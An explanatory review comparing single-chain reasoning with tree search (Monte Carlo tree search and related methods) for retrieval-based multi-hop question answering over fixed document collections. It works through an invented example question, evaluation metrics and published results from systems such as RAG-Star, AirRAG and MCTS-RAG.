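# Tree search or a single chain of reasoning for multi-hop question answering over a fixed document collection

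## The task, and how a chain and a tree work through the same question

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that need facts from two or more documents, where a system uses each document to help find the next. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example: when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born? A reader first has to work out that this is Thom Yorke, and only then can look up his birthday. Each of these steps is a hop, and the entity that connects them, here Thom Yorke, is the bridge entity. The task is hard for a search program because the question doesn't contain the bridge entity's name, so the program can't search for that name until the first hop has found it.

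A language model now usually does the reasoning and writes the search queries. In a single chain, it works through one sequence of steps, each building on the last. In tree search, a program around the model can have it try several rewordings, several ways of splitting the question and several answers, keep more than one partial line of reasoning, and choose among them. Researchers disagree about whether branching is worth the extra computation when both methods search the same documents in the same way.

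### The corpus and the retriever

A fixed corpus is a closed collection of documents, such as one snapshot of Wikipedia, that stays the same throughout the runs researchers compare. Researchers split the documents into passages, and a program called a retriever ranks the passages for each query and gives the model the top k. *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common set-up in which the corpus is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 100-word passages and k is five.

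Most retrievers use either keywords or embeddings. A keyword retriever such as BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into long lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. If the query says "teacher" and the passage says "apprenticed to", a keyword retriever will probably miss the passage. An embedding retriever will often find it, but may also return a passage about someone similar. With either method, the model receives only the top k passages, so it doesn't receive the passage at rank k + 1 even if that passage scored almost as well as the one above it.

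Early results on HotpotQA show how much this matters. Yang and colleagues searched once per question, using the question itself as the query, and kept ten paragraphs out of more than five million. The hit rate for the paragraphs they needed was about 56%. On questions with a bridge entity, their model's F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) was 59 when it received ten paragraphs that included the two right ones, and 30 when it had to rely on the search. F1 fell only from 55 to 51 on questions that compare two named things, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. Yang and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to the fact that the question usually contains both names.

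Searching again after each hop helps with the missing name, but a sensible query can still fail. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) examines 100 wrong answers from a seven-billion-parameter model that used BM25. In 48 of them, the query for the hop was reasonable, but the retriever returned an unhelpful passage. A method that tries a second wording could help in these cases.

If the corpus and retriever are held fixed, differences in score come from the reasoning procedure, provided that the model, k and the passage length also match. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 830 hard questions over a fixed set of about 100,000 documents. It answered 55.9% correctly with BM25. When they changed only the retriever, to a strong embedding retriever, it answered 70.1% correctly and made slightly fewer searches. Had one team tested a chain with BM25 and another a tree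 with the embedding retriever, the difference in retrievers alone would have made the tree look 14 points better. Live web search makes such comparisons even less reliable, since the pages and the ranking change from one week to the next.

Fixing the corpus also means that no method can fetch a new source. If the snapshot lacks a passage, searching more branches will not find it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the popular 2018 Wikipedia snapshot against the supporting documents of three standard question sets and found 295,331 documents missing. Of the 9,000 questions they drew for training, 3,321 had evidence that no retriever could return. Yet one of their models answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once during training, and 831 of them on every attempt. Zhao and colleagues think it mostly answered from memory. Some other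 page in the snapshot may also hold the same fact. After they added the missing documents, training methods that had looked nearly identical produced different results, so an incomplete corpus can hide real differences between methods as well as create false ones.

A fixed collection can also be small. *Reasoning in Trees* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested on pools of between 1,464 and 1,877 passages, each used for 200 questions. In a pool that small, a mediocre query has a fair chance of retrieving the right passage, so trying a second wording helps less than it would with five million paragraphs.

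### The questions and the scores

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of questions. For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and collected 112,779 questions meant to require both, so the standard question has two hops. They checked 100 questions by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the paragraphs and 2% had no answer.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues made 2WikiMultihopQA by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a structured database linked to Wikipedia (*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, 2020). Most of its 192,606 questions need information from two paragraphs, and one type needs information from four. In eight of the 100 samples they checked, the Wikipedia text did not match the Wikidata fact behind the question.

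MuSiQue has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (*MuSiQue*, 2021) composed them from single-hop questions in five older datasets, using trained models to filter out pairs whose later question could be answered without the answer to the earlier one. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) repeats a complaint that many of the three-hop and four-hop questions are unnatural and hard even for people to understand.

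Bamboogle is much smaller, with 125 two-hop questions. Annotators wrote them by hand after reading random Wikipedia articles and joining two unrelated facts about the topic (*ParallelSearch*, 2025). They meant the questions to be unanswerable by a direct web search, while keeping the evidence within Wikipedia (*ARBOR*, 2026). A single question moves the score by 0.8 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one method is better.

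Models can often answer questions in the larger sets without the evidence for every hop, and this weakness matters more for comparing chains with trees. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave three current models the passages directly, kept the questions the models answered correctly, and then deleted the evidence for one hop at a time. The deletion made the answer wrong in only 27.4% of cases on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text changed almost nothing, so shorter input alone does not explain the wrong answers. When the answer stayed correct, the models had remembered it or reached it by some shorter path. A higher score for final answers is therefore weak evidence that a method searched better.

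The standard scores for final answers are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference after normalisation (usually ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles) and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit and equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "1884" and the model answers "in 1884", EM is 0, P is 1/2, R is 1, and F1 is 2/3. Some researchers add a laxer score. *RAG-Star* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), for example, also reports Cover EM, which accepts any answer that contains the reference. Under all three scores, a correct answer can be marked wrong if the question has several right answers and the dataset lists only one. This is a problem for evaluating a method designed to find alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues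 estimate that it affects 27.6% of MuSiQue's training questions.

Evidence recall measures the search itself. In its stricter form, it is the share of supporting passages (those containing a fact that the answer depends on) that the retriever returned at any point in the run. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) uses a similar definition, the fraction of known relevant documents that the system has seen. A looser form is the share of questions for which the text of the answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved material. A system can answer correctly without full evidence, as the deletions by Tao and colleagues show, and it can fail EM despite perfect recall. In the error analysis in *PRISM* (2025), about 53% of the answers on MuSiQue that failed to match the reference, and about 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA, came after perfect evidence recall.

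### One invented question, worked three ways

The following question and its corpus of ten passages are invented. In which year did the railway reach the birthplace of the botanist Ilse Varn's teacher? Answering it takes three hops: finding the teacher, the teacher's birthplace, and the year.

1. Ilse Varn left home at fifteen. Her teacher, Otto Brill, found her lodgings.
2. Ilse Varn catalogued alpine mosses, a skill she learned from Clara Denholt.
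3. Otto Brill, born in Tarnholm, taught only the violin.
4. Clara Denholt, born in Orrenby, kept a private herbarium.
5. The railway reached Tarnholm in 1871.
6. The railway reached Orrenby in 1884.
7. The botanist Paul Renske, a teacher by training, mapped the Varn valley.
8. Varn's handbook of mosses went through four editions.
9. Tarnholm is a market town on the river Varn.
10. Orrenby has two churches and a harbour.

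Passages 1 and 2 are about two women with the same name, a violinist and a botanist. The supporting passages are 2, 4 and 6, and the answer is 1884. A toy keyword retriever counts how many of the query's main words occur in each passage and returns the two passages with the highest counts, so k is two.

*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes the usual loop for a single chain, in which the model reasons, acts (here, by sending a query), observes the result, and repeats. The model starts with the query "teacher of the botanist Ilse Varn". Passages 1 and 7 each contain three of the four main words, which in passage 7 come from mentions of a botanist, a teacher and a valley. Passage 2 contains only "Ilse" and "Varn" and falls below the cut-off. The model reads passage 1 and concludes that the teacher was Otto Brill. It sends "Otto Brill born" and gets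 passage 3, which leads it to Tarnholm. It then sends "railway reached Tarnholm", gets passage 5, and answers 1871.

The answer is wrong because of the first step, although every later step is sound. A man who taught only the violin is an unlikely teacher for a botanist, and a better model could have recognized this as a sign of error, gone back and run another query. Its work would still count as a single chain, because the definition excludes only an outside program that reopens earlier states. This model does not go back, and no outside program makes it do so.

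This run scores 0 on both EM and F1. Its strict evidence recall is one in three, because the last query also retrieved passage 6 as its second result. Passage 6 contains the answer, "1884", so the run counts as a success on the looser measure, which checks only whether the answer text appears in the retrieved passages. But the model had no basis for choosing that answer.

A tree search on the same question prompts the model for several possible next steps, and an evaluator (a vote, a prompted model or a trained scoring model) rates the resulting partial lines of reasoning. One step is the query the chain used, which leads to Otto Brill. Another rewords the query as "Ilse Varn learned botany from". Passage 2 now has three matching words, so it ranks first and leads to Clara Denholt. A third step splits the question differently, asking who Ilse Varn was before asking who taught her. The query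 "Ilse Varn" returns passages 1 and 2, and since only passage 2 concerns plants, this step also leads to Denholt. The program merges the two Denholt lines and keeps both Brill and Denholt as candidates.

Each open line then runs through its two remaining hops, and the search ends with two answers, 1871 by way of Tarnholm and 1884 by way of Orrenby. Strict evidence recall is now complete, but whether the final answer is right depends on the evaluator. If the evaluator takes the violin into account, it will mark the Brill line down. If it rewards passages that match the question word for word, it may well score the Brill line higher, because Brill's passage contains the word "teacher", and the tree will then give the same wrong answer as the chain. The tree has also made seven retrieval calls, three at the first hop and two for each open line, compared with the chain's three, not counting any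 calls to the evaluator.

A third option is to sample several complete chains, which Wang and colleagues treat separately from the tree. The model works through the whole question several times with some randomness in its wording, and the program compares only the final answers, commonly by majority vote. Suppose three chains run on the Varn question. Two open with nearly the same query as before and finish at 1871. The third happens to use the word "learned" in its query about Varn's teacher and finishes at 1884. Together the chains retrieve all the supporting passages in nine retrieval calls, but the vote goes two to one for 1871, the wrong year. With luckier sampling, the vote would have favored 1884. Because the chains don't share their findings, none of them can use the disagreement about the teacher right after the first hop, when it would be most useful.

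The example is contrived. The names collide, passage 2 is worded unhelpfully, and k is very small. With k at three, the chain would very likely have retrieved passage 2 at the first hop. Experiments are needed to find out how often real questions behave like this.

### Two things called a tree

Researchers use the word "tree" for two different structures. The branches of a search tree are alternative ways to answer the question, and only one has to succeed, whereas a decomposition tree splits the question into parts that must all be answered.

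RAG-Star builds a search tree in which each node holds a sub-query and its answer. From a node, Jiang and colleagues sample several alternative next sub-queries. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against little-tried ones, to choose which node to extend. A path that goes wrong uses some computation but need not do any other harm, as long as the search ends up following a different path.

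Shi and colleagues build a decomposition tree. Their system splits the question into sub-questions, either independent ones whose results it merges or dependent ones in which each answer is used to ask the next. It answers the leaves from retrieved passages and combines the results upwards. For the Varn question, the tree would contain the teacher, the birthplace and the year, each depending on the one before, so taking Otto Brill for the teacher would make the final answer wrong, as it did in the single chain. Every part added to a decomposition tree is therefore another step that can fail, whereas a new branch in a search tree is another chance to find the right answer, though it can also give the evaluator another wrong answer to select by mistake.

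The distinction between a chain and a tree is less clear in real systems. Before any retrieval, Shi and colleagues' system generates five candidate decompositions and keeps the one whose shape, measured by depth and number of nodes, is most common. If the retrieved evidence does not yield an answer, the system rephrases the question and starts over. The method therefore considers alternatives, but it does not pursue rival answers in parallel as the Varn search did. Shi and colleagues report average gains of 7.0 points of F1 and 6.0 of EM over earlier methods. Despite the paper's title, these gains are evidence for careful decomposition, which a single chain can also do, rather than for tree search.

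Leaving search trees aside, the disagreement is over three questions. Does branching find supporting passages that a competent chain would miss, given that the chain can reword its queries after a bad result? Does the extra evidence justify the extra retrievals, or would a chain allowed seven retrievals do as well on the Varn question as the tree did with seven? When the branches end in different years, does the program have any way to identify 1884 as the one to trust?

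## The case for branching over reasoning actions

On the Varn question, the model mistook Otto Brill for the botanist's teacher at the first hop, and every later step built on that mistake. People who favor branching think chains often fail this way, and that a program should keep other possible first steps available until it has some evidence for choosing between them. They also complain that most chains repeat one type of step, and so never try the step that would have worked.

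### Early commitment and its costs

MuSiQue includes a question about where the water under Bartram's Covered Bridge, in Pennsylvania, ends up. An iterative system retrieved a passage that placed the bridge over Crum Creek, wrote that it still had to confirm this, and repeated itself until it ran out of steps. Crum Creek flows into the Delaware River, so the system needed only one more query to find the answer. In *AirRAG*, Feng, Hao and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that a chain is easily "trapped in a narrow solution space". They think the risk is greater with smaller models.

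A chain can also continue without interruption from a wrong answer. The system in *GRASP* (2026) splits a question into sub-questions and gives each to a separate agent, along with the answers to the earlier ones. An agent can repeat its own search, but no later step can revisit its answer once it has committed to one. If that answer is wrong, every later agent builds on it and uses its whole token budget on a line of reasoning that can no longer be correct.

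Branching matters more as questions require more hops. Suppose a model gets each hop right 80% of the time, independently. A single chain then gets three hops right 51% of the time (0.8³). If the model instead produces two independent candidates at each hop, and an evaluator always recognizes a right one, a hop fails only when both candidates are wrong. Each hop then succeeds 96% of the time, and all three succeed 88% of the time. If the evaluator picks the right candidate in only three out of four cases where one is right and one is wrong, the three-hop figure drops to 68%. If it guesses, the figure is 51%, the same as for the chain. These numbers are invented, and real candidates are less independent, since the same model writes both after reading similar passages. Even in this example, branching helps only if the candidates really differ and the evaluator does better than chance.

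In *TreeSeeker*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the chain's weakness the premature commitment problem. Early in a search, several queries, sources or guesses look plausible, and the agent can't yet tell which will lead to reliable evidence. It may keep extending a weak line if it follows the best-looking option, or waste its budget on disconnected attempts if it tries alternatives without any rule. In their view, the agent needs a controlled way to try an option, give up on it and go back.

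Strong recent models can also get stuck on a wrong guess. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions over about 100,000 fixed documents. Both models sometimes tried a guess from memory. When the guess failed, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching within the same weak guess, and it scored much lower overall. For example, if asked about a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside, both might first try the well-known chain Ichiran, but GPT-5.5 would be more likely to drop it when the clues didn't fit. This is stronger evidence that a single chain can get stuck than that branching is needed to fix it, because GPT-5.5 returned to the clues within a single chain, with no outside program to send it back.

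How often early commitment matters depends on the questions. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) distinguishes direct search states, where the next lookup is clear, from divergent ones, where several remain plausible, and labels each failed run by its earliest error. Early exploration errors dominate on BrowseComp, a set of very hard open-web questions. On FRAMES and GAIA, two other research task sets, more of the failures come later, when the agent uses a tool or assembles the answer. Many questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA name a person or a work to look up first, so they probably start in a direct state. If so, the case for branching should be weaker there than on BrowseComp-Plus.

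The separate complaint about style is that IterDRAG, a chain method from Google DeepMind, produces every step the same way, by asking a follow-up question, retrieving passages and writing an intermediate answer. Feng and colleagues argue that different questions call for different steps, and that the available actions determine what a search can reach. In the Varn question, rewording the query as "Ilse Varn learned botany from" led to Clara Denholt. This part of the argument does not require a tree, though, since a chain could choose from the same actions.

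### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Most of the systems that branch over reasoning actions use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The program builds the tree gradually and spends more effort on lines that have gone well so far. Each node is a partial line of reasoning and holds two numbers: N, the number of times the search has passed through it, and V, the average reward from those passes. One pass, or rollout, has four steps:

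1. Selection: the program starts at the question and moves from each node to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expansion: the language model writes several possible next steps from that node, and each becomes a new child.
3. Simulation: the program continues from a new child to a finished answer, or to a set depth, and gives the result a reward r.
4. Backpropagation: the program passes r back up the path. For every node on it, the new average is (V × N + r) / (N + 1), and N then goes up by one.

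On the Varn question, one rollout might reach 1871 through Otto Brill, and another might reach 1884 through Clara Denholt. If the second earned a higher reward, most later rollouts would go through Denholt.

The score used in selection is usually UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For a node s with parent p, it is

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

The first term favors children with high average values. The second is a bonus for children with few visits, whose averages are still unreliable, and it grows slowly as the search visits their siblings. The weight w sets how much the bonus counts.

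Suppose a parent has 10 visits. Child A has an average reward of 0.6 over 7 visits, and child B has 0.5 over 3. Since ln 10 is about 2.30, the bonus before weighting is √(2.30 / 7) = 0.57 for A and √(2.30 / 3) = 0.88 for B. With a weight of w = 1, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.38, so the program explores B despite its lower average reward. With w = 0.2, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.68, so the program chooses A. The program switches from A to B when w rises above about 0.33.

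If the program chooses B and the rollout earns a reward of 0, B's average falls from 0.5 to 0.375. With 11 visits to the parent and w = 1, B then scores 1.15 and A scores 1.19, so the next rollout returns to A. If the reward were 1 instead, B's average would rise to 0.625 and the program would choose B again.

The case for branching depends on the reward. The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, but no such rules determine whether an answer to a multi-hop question is correct. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of the field, that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as unit tests do for code. Retrieval tasks allow only partial checking, and they describe the rewards for these tasks as fragile if noisy. For such tasks, they also suggest a different form of backpropagation, which scores a line of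 reasoning by its weakest step instead of the average of its steps. This suits multi-hop questions because one wrong hop usually makes the answer wrong. Wei and colleagues expect a large search to bring little benefit on short or easy problems.

### A reward from checking memory against the corpus

RAG-Star, from December 2024, was an early attempt to build such a reward for multi-hop questions. The model writes a sub-query and answers it from memory. The retriever then fetches five passages for the sub-query, and a separate reward model compares the answer with them. Jiang and colleagues had the model answer before seeing the passages because they worried that retrieved text would conflict with what it already knew and confuse it.

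The reward is r = r_a × r_q. The answer score r_a is 3 if the passages support the answer the model gave from memory, 2 if they contradict it and 1 if they do neither. A contradicted answer scores higher than an unverifiable one because the program replaces it with an answer from the passages and continues from that. In one run on 2WikiMultihopQA, the model gave 1998 from memory as a person's year of birth, the program corrected the year from the passages, and the node received a 2. The query score r_q is 1 if the sub-query makes sense given the earlier steps and 0 if it doesn't, so an illogical sub-query makes the whole reward 0. Because the reward model scores each new node immediately, RAG-Star doesn't have to continue every branch to a final answer.

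On the Varn question, this check would fail at the first hop. The query "teacher of the botanist Ilse Varn" returns the passage about Otto Brill. If the model had guessed Brill, the node would score 3. If it had guessed someone else, the program would probably substitute Brill and score the node 2. The reward measures agreement with the retrieved passage, so a query that finds the wrong woman can still receive the top score.

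The weight also makes the search rather greedy. RAG-Star sets w to 0.2, while its rewards run from 0 to 3. It allows at most 50 rollouts with three new sub-queries each, so a parent is unlikely to have more than 150 visits. Even at 150, a child with a single visit gets a bonus of only 0.2 × √(ln 150), or about 0.45. If that child's average is half a point behind, it will not be selected again unless the leading child's average falls.

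Jiang and colleagues compared RAG-Star with six simpler methods. With GPT-4o doing the reasoning and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the reward model, RAG-Star reached an EM of 48 on HotpotQA, 48 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 29 on MuSiQue. The best simpler method on each dataset scored 47, 38 and 23. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B doing the reasoning, RAG-Star scored 46, 38 and 22, against 40, 22 and 13 for the best simpler methods.

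The comparison used only 100 questions per dataset. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 5 points when p is one half and n is 100. The error on the difference between two such scores can reach about 7 points if the scores are independent, and is usually smaller when both methods answer the same questions. The one-point lead on HotpotQA is too small to distinguish from chance, and the six-point lead on MuSiQue could also be chance. Llama's 16-point lead on 2WikiMultihopQA is harder to attribute to chance.

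The simpler methods were also weak baselines. The one most like a search chain splits the question and retrieves passages for each part. With GPT-4o, it scored 19 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 25 for retrieving once. The best simpler method on that dataset used step-by-step reasoning without retrieval and scored 38.

In an ablation on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Jiang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time. With Llama, Cover EM fell from 75 for the full system to 71 without the query score, 70 without the corrections, 67 without the retrieved passages and 66 without the answer score. With GPT-4o, it fell by 2 to 7 points. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions. The full GPT-4o system also scored an F1 of 68 in this experiment but 60 or 61, depending on the reward model, in the main results on the same dataset.

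None of these variants removes the tree. The closest test of branching varied the maximum number of rollouts from 10 to 60 on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the limits of the model's knowledge. The results support checking remembered answers against a corpus and suggest that some extra search helps on yes-or-no questions, but they don't separate the effect of the tree from the effects of the corrections and the reward model. The reward model may matter a good deal. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge of Llama's reasoning, EM on MuSiQue dropped from 22 to 13, level with the best simpler method.

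### A wider choice of steps

AirRAG addresses the complaint that chains repeat one style of step. Feng and colleagues define five actions:

- System analysis looks at the whole question and plans or splits it.
- Direct answer uses the model's memory alone.
- Retrieval-answer fetches passages and answers from them.
- Query transformation rewords a query, makes it more general, splits it or adds a follow-up.
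- Summary-answer combines the earlier steps into a final answer.

The analysis and direct answer actions can come only at the start. The model then alternates between retrieval and query transformation for up to four rounds and ends with a summary. On the question about Bartram's Covered Bridge, analysis split the question in two, retrieval found Crum Creek, and query transformation turned the second half into "What is the mouth of Crum Creek?" The passages described two creeks of that name, one flowing into the Delaware and one into the Mohawk. The model chose the right one, following a single line of reasoning throughout without needing to backtrack.

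To save computation, AirRAG removes duplicate outputs after each action and keeps only one of any rollouts that follow the same sequence of states. A simpler version, AirRAG-Lite, drops the system analysis and direct answer actions.

The main experiment used the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot, an embedding retriever that returned the top five results for each query, and 1,000 questions from each dataset. Feng and colleagues allowed one rollout and one output per action. The table gives F1 averaged over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, calculated from their scores for each dataset. IterDRAG and Search-o1 are chains that Feng and colleagues ran themselves. Search-o1 lets a model retrieve passages while reasoning whenever it is unsure of a fact.

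| Model | IterDRAG | Search-o1 | AirRAG-Lite (three actions) | AirRAG (five actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.8 | 47.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.0 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 57.5 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 57.8 | 59.3 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

AirRAG leads both chains by at least six points with every model. The two extra actions add 9.4 points for the smallest model but less than one point for the largest with thinking on. A likely explanation is that weak models benefit from an explicit instruction to plan first, while strong models plan without one.

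With one rollout, this may not be much of a tree search. Feng and colleagues explain in an appendix that one rollout still means one complete simulation at each decision step, so the program is not quite a plain chain. But UCT compares children by the results of earlier rollouts, and here there are hardly any.

A second experiment varied the amount of sampling. Average F1 was 49.8 for IterDRAG and 62.9 for AirRAG with one output per action. Three outputs per action raised it to 63.4. The best setting, at 65.1, took three outputs only for system analysis and query transformation, and made the wording of both more random by raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely words, from 0.8 to 1.0. The other actions gave nearly the same output each time, so repeating them added little. AirRAG's total gain over IterDRAG was 15.3 points, of which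 13.1 came without repeated sampling. Repeated sampling mattered somewhat more for accuracy (here the same measure as Cover EM), which rose from 45.9 for IterDRAG to 58.8 with one output per action, 62.1 with three and 63.9 with the best setting.

The score of 62.9 in this experiment came from 32 rollouts. But the 14-billion-parameter model in the table gained 11 points over IterDRAG with only one rollout, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the other 31. The two experiments may differ in other settings, though, and Feng and colleagues find that accuracy rises with more rollouts, fastest at the beginning.

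The reward gives another reason to doubt that the search contributed much. In the main text, Feng and colleagues base it on whether the rollout reaches the correct answer. A program can check this on training questions, but it doesn't have the answers to test questions. For those, according to the appendix, every finished answer gets a reward of 1 when there is one output per action. Every visited child therefore has an average reward of 1, and UCT picks the child with the fewest visits. The program works through the options evenly, and the rewards don't help it identify the better ones. With three outputs, the reward is the agreement among the three final answers.

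The program measures agreement by comparing the words in each answer with those in every answer, including itself. For each comparison, it divides the number of distinct words the two answers share by the number of distinct words in both combined. An answer's score is the average of these results. For the answers "1884", "in 1884" and "1871", the first scores (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.5, the second also scores 0.5, and the third scores 0.33. The measure favors common answers, so three chains that repeat the same mistake would all score well.

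Once the rollouts are complete, the program has to choose among their answers. Feng and colleagues tried two agreement scores, one based on word overlap and one on embeddings, as well as a final summary in which the model reads all the candidates, and a trained reward model. The agreement scores did only slightly better than the average candidate. The summary did much better, and the reward model did best. However, they trained the reward model on more than 156,000 reasoning paths, built from 8,000 questions with known answers from each dataset, so the method is no longer training-free when it uses this model.

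Letting IterDRAG's single chain read more did not bring it level with AirRAG. Feng and colleagues also compared the methods under limits on total input, using the 14-billion-parameter model and about a million documents. AirRAG averaged 65.6 F1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, while IterDRAG reached only 58.0 with a limit of 128,000.

Chains trained to search compare better with AirRAG. ReSearch, a chain trained by reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, roughly equals AirRAG's average accuracy over the three datasets (52.2% to 52.3%), though it is 2.4 points behind on F1. AirRAG's results are good evidence for offering the model several kinds of step and for making a small model plan, but they are weak evidence for the tree, because no experiment gives a single chain the same five actions and prompts.

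### More rollouts, on the open web

*MCTS-RAG* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on repeated search. It adds retrieval to rStar, a method that searches over reasoning steps using only the model's memory. The six actions are answering directly, reasoning quickly, splitting the question, retrieving before the next reasoning step, splitting and retrieving together, and summarising. In a retrieval step, the model writes a query, runs it, judges whether the results are relevant and consistent, and summarises what it keeps.

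MCTS-RAG chooses its final answer by a weighted vote among lines of reasoning. Each line's weight is the product of the rewards at its nodes. The program groups lines whose answers mean the same thing, adds up the weights in each group, and divides each sum by the total weight. Suppose one line answers 1884 with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for a weight of 0.73. Two other lines answer 1871, each with rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, for a weight of 0.49 each. The scores are 0.43 for 1884 and 0.57 for 1871, so the program answers 1871, even though the evaluator rated both of those lines lower than the line that answered 1884.

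The main experiment used four rollouts, a maximum depth of five and two small models. On ComplexWebQA (multi-step web questions), Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.4% with MCTS-RAG and 49.5% with Search-o1. The scores were 64.6% and 54.5% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and 68.3% and 64.4% on FoolMeTwice (fact-checking). None of these three datasets is among the four that supply most of the evidence on chains and trees. Most of the ComplexWebQA percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 101, so the test set probably had about that many questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 5 points.

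Hu and colleagues gave every method the same retrieval tools, including Bing search. ComplexWebQA came with its own web snippets and FoolMeTwice with its own documents, but the material for GPQA came from Wikipedia and Bing. The GPQA result in particular therefore does not compare the methods over a fixed corpus.

The ablation switched off the two retrieval actions for Qwen2.5-7B. Restoring them raised the tree's score from 32.3% to 53.2% on the science questions in GPQA and from 50.4% to 66.5% on the fact-checking in FoolMeTwice, but only from 55.5% to 56.7% on ComplexWebQA, where the tree had already beaten Search-o1 without retrieval.

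The "enable all" scores should match the main results, since the model and the actions are the same. They are lower by 4.7, 11.4 and 1.8 points, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why. The ablation may have used different questions or fewer rollouts. On GPQA the gap is larger than MCTS-RAG's lead over Search-o1, so using the ablation's score would put MCTS-RAG about a point behind.

Increasing the number of rollouts from 4 to 16 raised scores from 61.4% to 71.2% on ComplexWebQA, from 68.3% to 74.1% on FoolMeTwice and from 64.6% to 84.3% on GPQA, although going from 4 to 8 made almost no difference on the last two. Unlike RAG-Star's, these scores had not levelled off by 16 rollouts. The 84.3% on GPQA is extraordinarily high for a model of this size, and Bing may have returned pages that discuss the questions themselves.

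Hu and colleagues show that this tree depends on its retrieval actions on two of the three datasets, and that it improves with more search. They don't show that a chain would have done worse with the same extra computation, since none of the chains got four attempts, let alone sixteen. They also list cases in which the search amplified an early retrieval error, which branching should prevent.

### One system run as a chain and as a tree

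A better test runs the same system with and without branching. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Man and Nguyen, 2026) presents Co-E, a system that keeps notes as short text snippets and as a graph of facts, such as who was whose father. After every step, the program updates each set of notes from the other. It can run as a chain or with Monte Carlo tree search, using the same notes and retrieval. All branches of the tree share the notes, so on the Varn question the conflict between Brill and Denholt would appear there as soon as the program had found both.

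With the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, replacing the single chain with a tree raised exact match (EM) from 59.6 to 61.8 on HotpotQA, from 70.1 to 72.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, from 49.3 to 52.5 on MuSiQue and from 66.4 to 70.0 on Bamboogle. The gains are small, but the tree scored higher on all four datasets. The chain's notes made a larger difference on Bamboogle, where its score fell by 13.9 points when Man and Nguyen stopped its two sets of notes from updating each other, compared with the 3.6 points gained from the tree.

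On two other datasets, the system answered questions from a fixed graph of facts. Tree search added 0.2 points on WebQSP, where most questions are short and the path to the answer is often obvious. As the early commitment argument predicts, it added more, 4.8 points, on ComplexWebQuestions, where several paths may look plausible.

Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of branching. The tree mode makes more model calls and includes steps for rephrasing the question and for self-correction, as well as a verifier that comments on candidate answers, while the chain mode only generates and answers sub-questions. If these extras help, the two to four points overestimate what branching itself contributed to this system. Both modes can also look up facts in live Wikidata, the database behind 2WikiMultihopQA, so their absolute scores are not comparable with those of systems that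 search only text.

### Letting the model decide where to go back

Newer systems keep the tree but drop the visit counts. In TreeSeeker, a language model considers whether to continue a branch, try an alternative, or prune a branch and return to an earlier point. It rates each option's expected progress (value), the information it might yield (uncertainty) and its risk of being misleading as low, medium or high. The program converts these ratings to 0, 1 and 2 and picks the option with the highest value + uncertainty − risk. An untested alternative with medium value, high uncertainty and low risk (1 + 2 − 0 = 3) would beat a promising continuation with high value, low uncertainty and medium risk (2 + 0 − 1 = 1).

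Shi, Ma and colleagues report that TreeSeeker scored 56.3 on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of web research questions. Removing its ratings lowered the score by 4.3 points, and removing its ability to branch and return lowered it by 8.3. The 8.3-point drop is direct evidence for branching, because the rest of the system stayed in place. But TreeSeeker searches the live web rather than a fixed collection, and a system designed to backtrack may do worse without that ability than a system designed as a single chain.

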